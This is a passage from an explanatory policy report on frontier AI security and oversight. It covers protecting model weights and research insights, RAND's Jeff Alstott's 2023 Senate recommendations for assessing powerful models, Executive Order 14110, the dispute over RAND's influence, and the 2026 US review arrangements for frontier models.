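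Insights are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A researcher might reveal an important one in a phone call. The report lists 44 attack vectors. It mainly recommends dividing information so that few people know all of any important method. At the highest level, this could mean banning remote work on sensitive insights, restricting travel and providing living quarters on site.

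The evidence is more limited than for weights. It comes mainly from 20 experts, half of whom attended a May 2025 workshop in person. They made yes-or-no judgments about each vector, which the researchers combined into a five-point score. A high score may therefore reflect how many experts considered an attack feasible rather than how easy it would be.

### What secrecy buys when open-weight models are close behind

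Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. Nevo and colleagues accept that guarding individual copies then has no value. The harder case is a secret model with a close public substitute. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Spending years on SL4 may seem excessive if an attacker can wait three months and download something similar. Google says that stronger security brings limited benefit when comparable public models have less protection.

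Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, according to US security agencies, China-based companies are training their own models on the outputs of American frontier models, a method called distillation. If this helps open-weight developers keep up, guarding the weights alone will do little to preserve a lead.

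For many kinds of misuse, then, secrecy mostly delays the threat. A few months can still matter if governments and companies use them to repair software or prepare for a biological threat. Raschka's figure is based on general benchmarks of public models, so the gap may be different for a particular dangerous ability, and an unreleased model may be further ahead.

The best reply to the objection concerns models that can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues treat protecting these models as the main use for SL5, because whoever has one could use it to help build better models. If automation made a developer's research four times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to a year of progress at the old pace. A state with enough computing power could steal the model and continue from there. Harjas argues that such a theft would remove the lead just when the developer most needed that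 time to slow down and work on safety.

This reply assumes that the stolen model would work nearly as well elsewhere. Google expects early acceleration to come from models combined with a company's tools and working methods, which makes the weights alone less valuable, and recommends only SL3 at that stage. It recommends SL4 once a model can do the research by itself. The case for the highest levels therefore depends on whether closed developers have such a model well before anyone publishes an equivalent one. Developers have to start preparing before they know the answer, because the necessary buildings and hardware take years.

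## How Alstott proposed that governments assess frontier AI

In September 2023, before RAND had published the results of its biological experiment, Alstott asked the Senate to make securing powerful AI models a legal duty. This was one of six recommendations in his testimony. Together, they would let the government follow a model from the computers used to train it to its release. Alstott presented them as building on earlier testimony by Jason Matheny, RAND's president.

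### The six recommendations

1. Owners of large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, would report them to the government and secure them. They would also check the identity of any customer whose computation was large enough to train a powerful model.
2. Developers of powerful models, and the companies running their hardware, would have to prevent theft and leaks during and after training. Alstott suggested applying this to frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times more than any earlier model.
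3. These models would also undergo an independent assessment of whether the model or its spread would threaten national security.
4. Companies and government agencies would get a safe harbour for sharing safety and security problems and working on solutions. (A safe harbour usually protects people from legal penalties for what they disclose.)
5. Providers of gene synthesis, including cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop machines, would have to know who their customers are.
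6. Synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, would require screening for its potential to cause disease.

The first four proposals deal with AI models. They apply early in a model's life because Alstott thought nobody could stop a model from spreading once its developer had published it in full. The last two would make dangerous DNA harder to obtain, whether or not the buyer had used AI.

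### One model's path through the system

If a developer rents a cluster just over the 10,000-chip threshold, the owner will already have reported the cluster and then has to identify the developer.

Each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2023. Training uses perhaps 40% of that, partly because chips are idle while data reaches them. The cluster therefore performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second. It needs 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 operations. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips.

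With the cluster threshold, the government would thus know who could train such a model well before anyone had done so. Most work on a cluster of this size would not lead to an assessment, since a month of training uses only about 10^25 operations. As chips got faster, a fixed number of them would represent more and more computing power, while the threshold of 10^26 operations would stay the same. If chips became three times as fast, 10,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about 96 days.

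The developer plans to use more than 10^26 operations in training, so it needs a risk assessment before training starts. Because there is no model to test yet, the assessors would presumably have to rely on the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of earlier models.

During training, the assessment continues with safety evaluations and red-team tests at regular intervals. If these take place every 70 days, the third round, on day 210, might show that the model can now correctly explain a step in making a virus that earlier versions got wrong. The developer would then have 80 days of training left to change the data or develop safeguards. Alstott argued that fixing problems found at this stage would save companies time and money.

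A final review comes just before release. If the model is still not safe enough, the government could hold back its release and further development until the developer deals with the problem. The developer could also use the safe harbour to warn competitors about what it found.

Alstott did not specify the tests, the pass mark, how long a review could take or how a developer could appeal. The tests would be especially difficult to settle, because RAND's biological experiment took seven weeks and could detect only a large effect, while quicker tests of a model's knowledge do not measure uplift. An assessor working to a training schedule might therefore have to decide whether to impose a hold using fairly weak evidence.

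### Rocket launches and "responsible AI"

Alstott compared the independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He explained the comparison when Senator James Lankford asked the witnesses to define "responsible AI". According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Alstott said the term was like "responsible cars" or "responsible rocket ships", and that physics has no such thing as a responsible launch. The agency instead starts with a particular harm, a rocket falling on people's houses, and approves only launches that point away from them. He wanted AI reviewers to start the same way, with the largest threats to national security and public safety.

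Lankford replied that Congress would eventually need statutory language. He wanted to agree on a set of values and build on them instead of putting a fence around the technology. Alstott later said that Americans have diverse values but largely agree about national security and public safety, which made these a good place to start. That is a strong argument for beginning with weapons that could kill millions, but it offers little guidance on questions of harm that people disagree about, such as what counts as an unfair decision by an AI system.

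The analogy also makes the assessment sound easier than it is. Engineers can calculate where a failed rocket is likely to land, but Alstott himself testified that the sciences of explaining AI behaviour and testing for dangerous capabilities were in their infancy.

When Senator Maggie Hassan asked what research would make AI safer, Alstott gave the example of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings to learn how it represents concepts and makes decisions. Alstott, who called himself a lapsed neuroscientist, compared this to neuroscience without the surgery. He thought researchers needed to see these internal workings to make strong claims about what a model would and would not do.

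He added the condition that interpretability, or any other safety technique, has to keep pace as models become more complex and powerful. The weight analysis in TrojAI shows how a technique can fall behind, because it worked best on small models.

### Who would have the authority

Senator Mitt Romney asked who should be in charge. Alstott agreed with Senator Todd Young that existing agencies already had the authority to handle the vast majority of AI issues. The Department of Transportation could deal with self-driving cars, for example, and the Department of Health and Human Services with AI in medicine.

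Alstott said no part of government had clear authority and responsibility to stop someone from making or deploying a broadly capable AI that would predictably get millions of people killed. He said Congress could give the job to a new independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The chosen agency would need enough technical knowledge to understand a model and the power to block its release.

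Gregory Allen, another witness, doubted that the government had the staff for such work. He had been director of strategy and policy at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which could have 100 civil servants or military personnel. The military assigned people to it who might know nothing about AI, and there was no programme to train them. The export-control agency had only 300 employees, while one Chinese chipmaker reportedly had 800 people working full time to avoid dependence on American technology. Despite these shortages, Allen favoured a new organisation for general AI systems.

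Alstott proposed that the responsible agency build relationships with experts elsewhere in government and in industry and draw on their knowledge. That would help with the shortage of experts, but many of the best-qualified people work for the companies under review. In 2025, Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, was still urging the government to improve its understanding of the technology. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) pointed out that the government was not developing the technology itself. He also recommended experiments with military uses and plans for emergencies such as a loss of control over AI.

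### Computing power and incident reporting

Training compute is only a rough proxy for danger. A small model specialised in biology might be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. At the historical rate described earlier, with computing needs halving every eight months, a developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, well below Alstott's threshold.

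*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, favors basing reviews of models on a test of dangerous capabilities, which the US government adopted in 2026. But nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer can estimate its training compute in advance. Alstott proposed using compute to decide which models to assess, and the assessment to decide whether they were dangerous. This is reasonable if the government updates the compute threshold and has another way to find dangerous small models.

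Dewey Murdick wanted to begin with information about harms already happening. He recommended voluntary and mandatory incident reporting, more skilled auditors and a catalogue of the powers agencies already had. He also suggested licensing the users of certain models, much as governments license drivers. He thought new organisations might be needed to fill gaps, but that they should start small and get more money as they reached clear milestones. He warned, from his own experience of new agencies, that a large initial budget makes mistakes easy.

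Incident reports would probably show problems that a planned assessment had missed. But they are a poor defence against an engineered pandemic, because the first report could come after the disease had begun to spread. Murdick was less worried about the most extreme risks, such as superintelligent systems, and thought there was still time to prepare for them. Both men wanted a clear mission and better evidence. They disagreed mainly about whether the government should have the power to hold back a model before anyone had reported harm.

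### The executive order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI six weeks after the hearing. It covered much more than Alstott had, including privacy, discrimination and employment, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

The order required developers of powerful models to tell the government about their training, security and safety tests. Its initial threshold for most models was also 10^26 operations. Owners of large clusters had to report them too, and the initial threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 of the chips in the example above. The order also provided for screening of synthetic DNA.

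The greatest difference was in independent assessment. The order required developers to report the results of their safety tests, but it did not require a model to pass an outside review or give officials the power to hold one.

Even the reporting duty was legally disputed. The administration relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents special powers over the supply of critical goods in wartime or an emergency. At a House of Representatives hearing, a member from South Carolina called this executive overreach and said the attorneys general of 20 states agreed. Alstott had told the senators that Congress needed to create the missing authority. Legislation would have avoided this dispute and been harder to undo than the order, which President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

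### The dispute over RAND's influence

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter to Matheny that RAND had apparently played an "outsized role" in drafting the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He said the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, and argued that it would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies.

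The resemblance is real, especially in the reporting of clusters and the 10^26 figure, but Cruz overstated it, because the order left out the mandatory outside assessment and the hold. The resemblance also does not show who wrote the text. Romney opened the September hearing by listing ideas he had already heard, including expert testing before a model's release and tracking the chips needed to train one. Matheny had also testified to Congress about AI that June (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

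Cruz based his claims about the drafting on reporting by Politico. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail by 27 September 2024. Neither his letter nor the hearing record contains a draft, an email or a contract showing which words, if any, came from Alstott. Alstott's influence in Congress is easier to trace, though only in general terms. A letter from the Office of Senator Reed (2024) cited the hearing when calling for protection against catastrophic risks from AI.

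Alstott has a reputation for influence. In October 2025, the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk interviewed him about how facts can shape technology policy. The written version, *RAND's Jeff Alstott on Facts and Policymaking* (2025), is subtitled "AI, Energy, and How to Matter in DC". The podcast version, *RAND's Jeff Alstott on How Facts Can Shape Tech Policymaking*, introduced him as the "fairy godfather of DC AI policy", but the nickname is not evidence that he helped draft a particular order.

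Cruz's other complaint was about money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $16 million in 2023. Of this, $5.5 million was for technology policy training and research. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023) records the other $10.5 million, which was awarded in October, the month of the order, to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

Alstott's centre, TASP, received a further $6 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2024) dates that gift to August 2024, so it cannot have paid for work on the order. Open Philanthropy separately gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity.

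Cruz wrongly called the foundation the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny also sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic.

These ties are a good reason for disclosure. They do not show that a donor or company dictated RAND's advice, and the Washington Examiner notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such support can still give wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates. The newspaper's investigation is about Matheny and another White House adviser, Benjamin Buchanan, and does not mention Alstott. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered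 only to Biden and senior White House staff.

RAND says that it screens projects for conflicts of interest, requires staff to disclose them and publishes the sources of funding for its research. Those protections are useful for published studies, but private advice to the White House is harder for outsiders to check. RAND could answer Cruz's question better by publishing what it contributed to the order than by relying on a general policy.

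### The US arrangements of 2026

The Trump administration at first rejected Biden's approach, but the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model changed the debate in April 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which requires a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

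Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them. They returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and got approval for a broad release in July.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing, because developers have seen what can happen to a company that does not cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June. The scheme remains formally voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this leaves gaps if developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks. Just Security argues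 that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute. The scheme can be both voluntary in law and a form of licensing in practice, since a developer may have strong reasons to submit a model even without a legal duty to do so.

| | Alstott's proposal | 2023 order | 2026 arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under review | Training compute | Training compute | Classified test of cyber abilities |
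| Timing | Before and during training, and before release | Reports during development | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who assesses the model | An independent assessor | The developer, which reports its tests | Government officials |
| Power to hold a model | Yes | No | None in the order, but officials have used export controls |

In practice, the 2026 arrangements come closer than Biden's order to the hold Alstott wanted, but they are narrower in other ways. The test covers cyber abilities, while his main concern was biological weapons, and the review comes when most development is over. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that various officials carry out the reviews, whereas Alstott wanted one part of government to have clear responsibility. During the review, developers limit their employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it, which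 fits his recommendation on preventing theft.

The secrecy is harder to defend. The White House finished the framework in August but decided not to publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some in the industry feared companies would stay out because they knew too little about the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was still asking which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) had raised a related concern in June, after reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been ordered to stop publishing its test results.

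Some confidentiality is necessary because a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. The government can still tell companies what procedure and deadlines they must follow and what the grounds for a hold are. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. Alstott's short proposal did not spell out either safeguard.

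Open-weight models remain a gap in Trump's 2026 AI framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, under the framework, nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. Alstott wanted models assessed before publication, when withholding them could still work. Under the framework, developers choose whether to take part in that assessment, and a source told Axios that China has no interest in earning the US government's goodwill.
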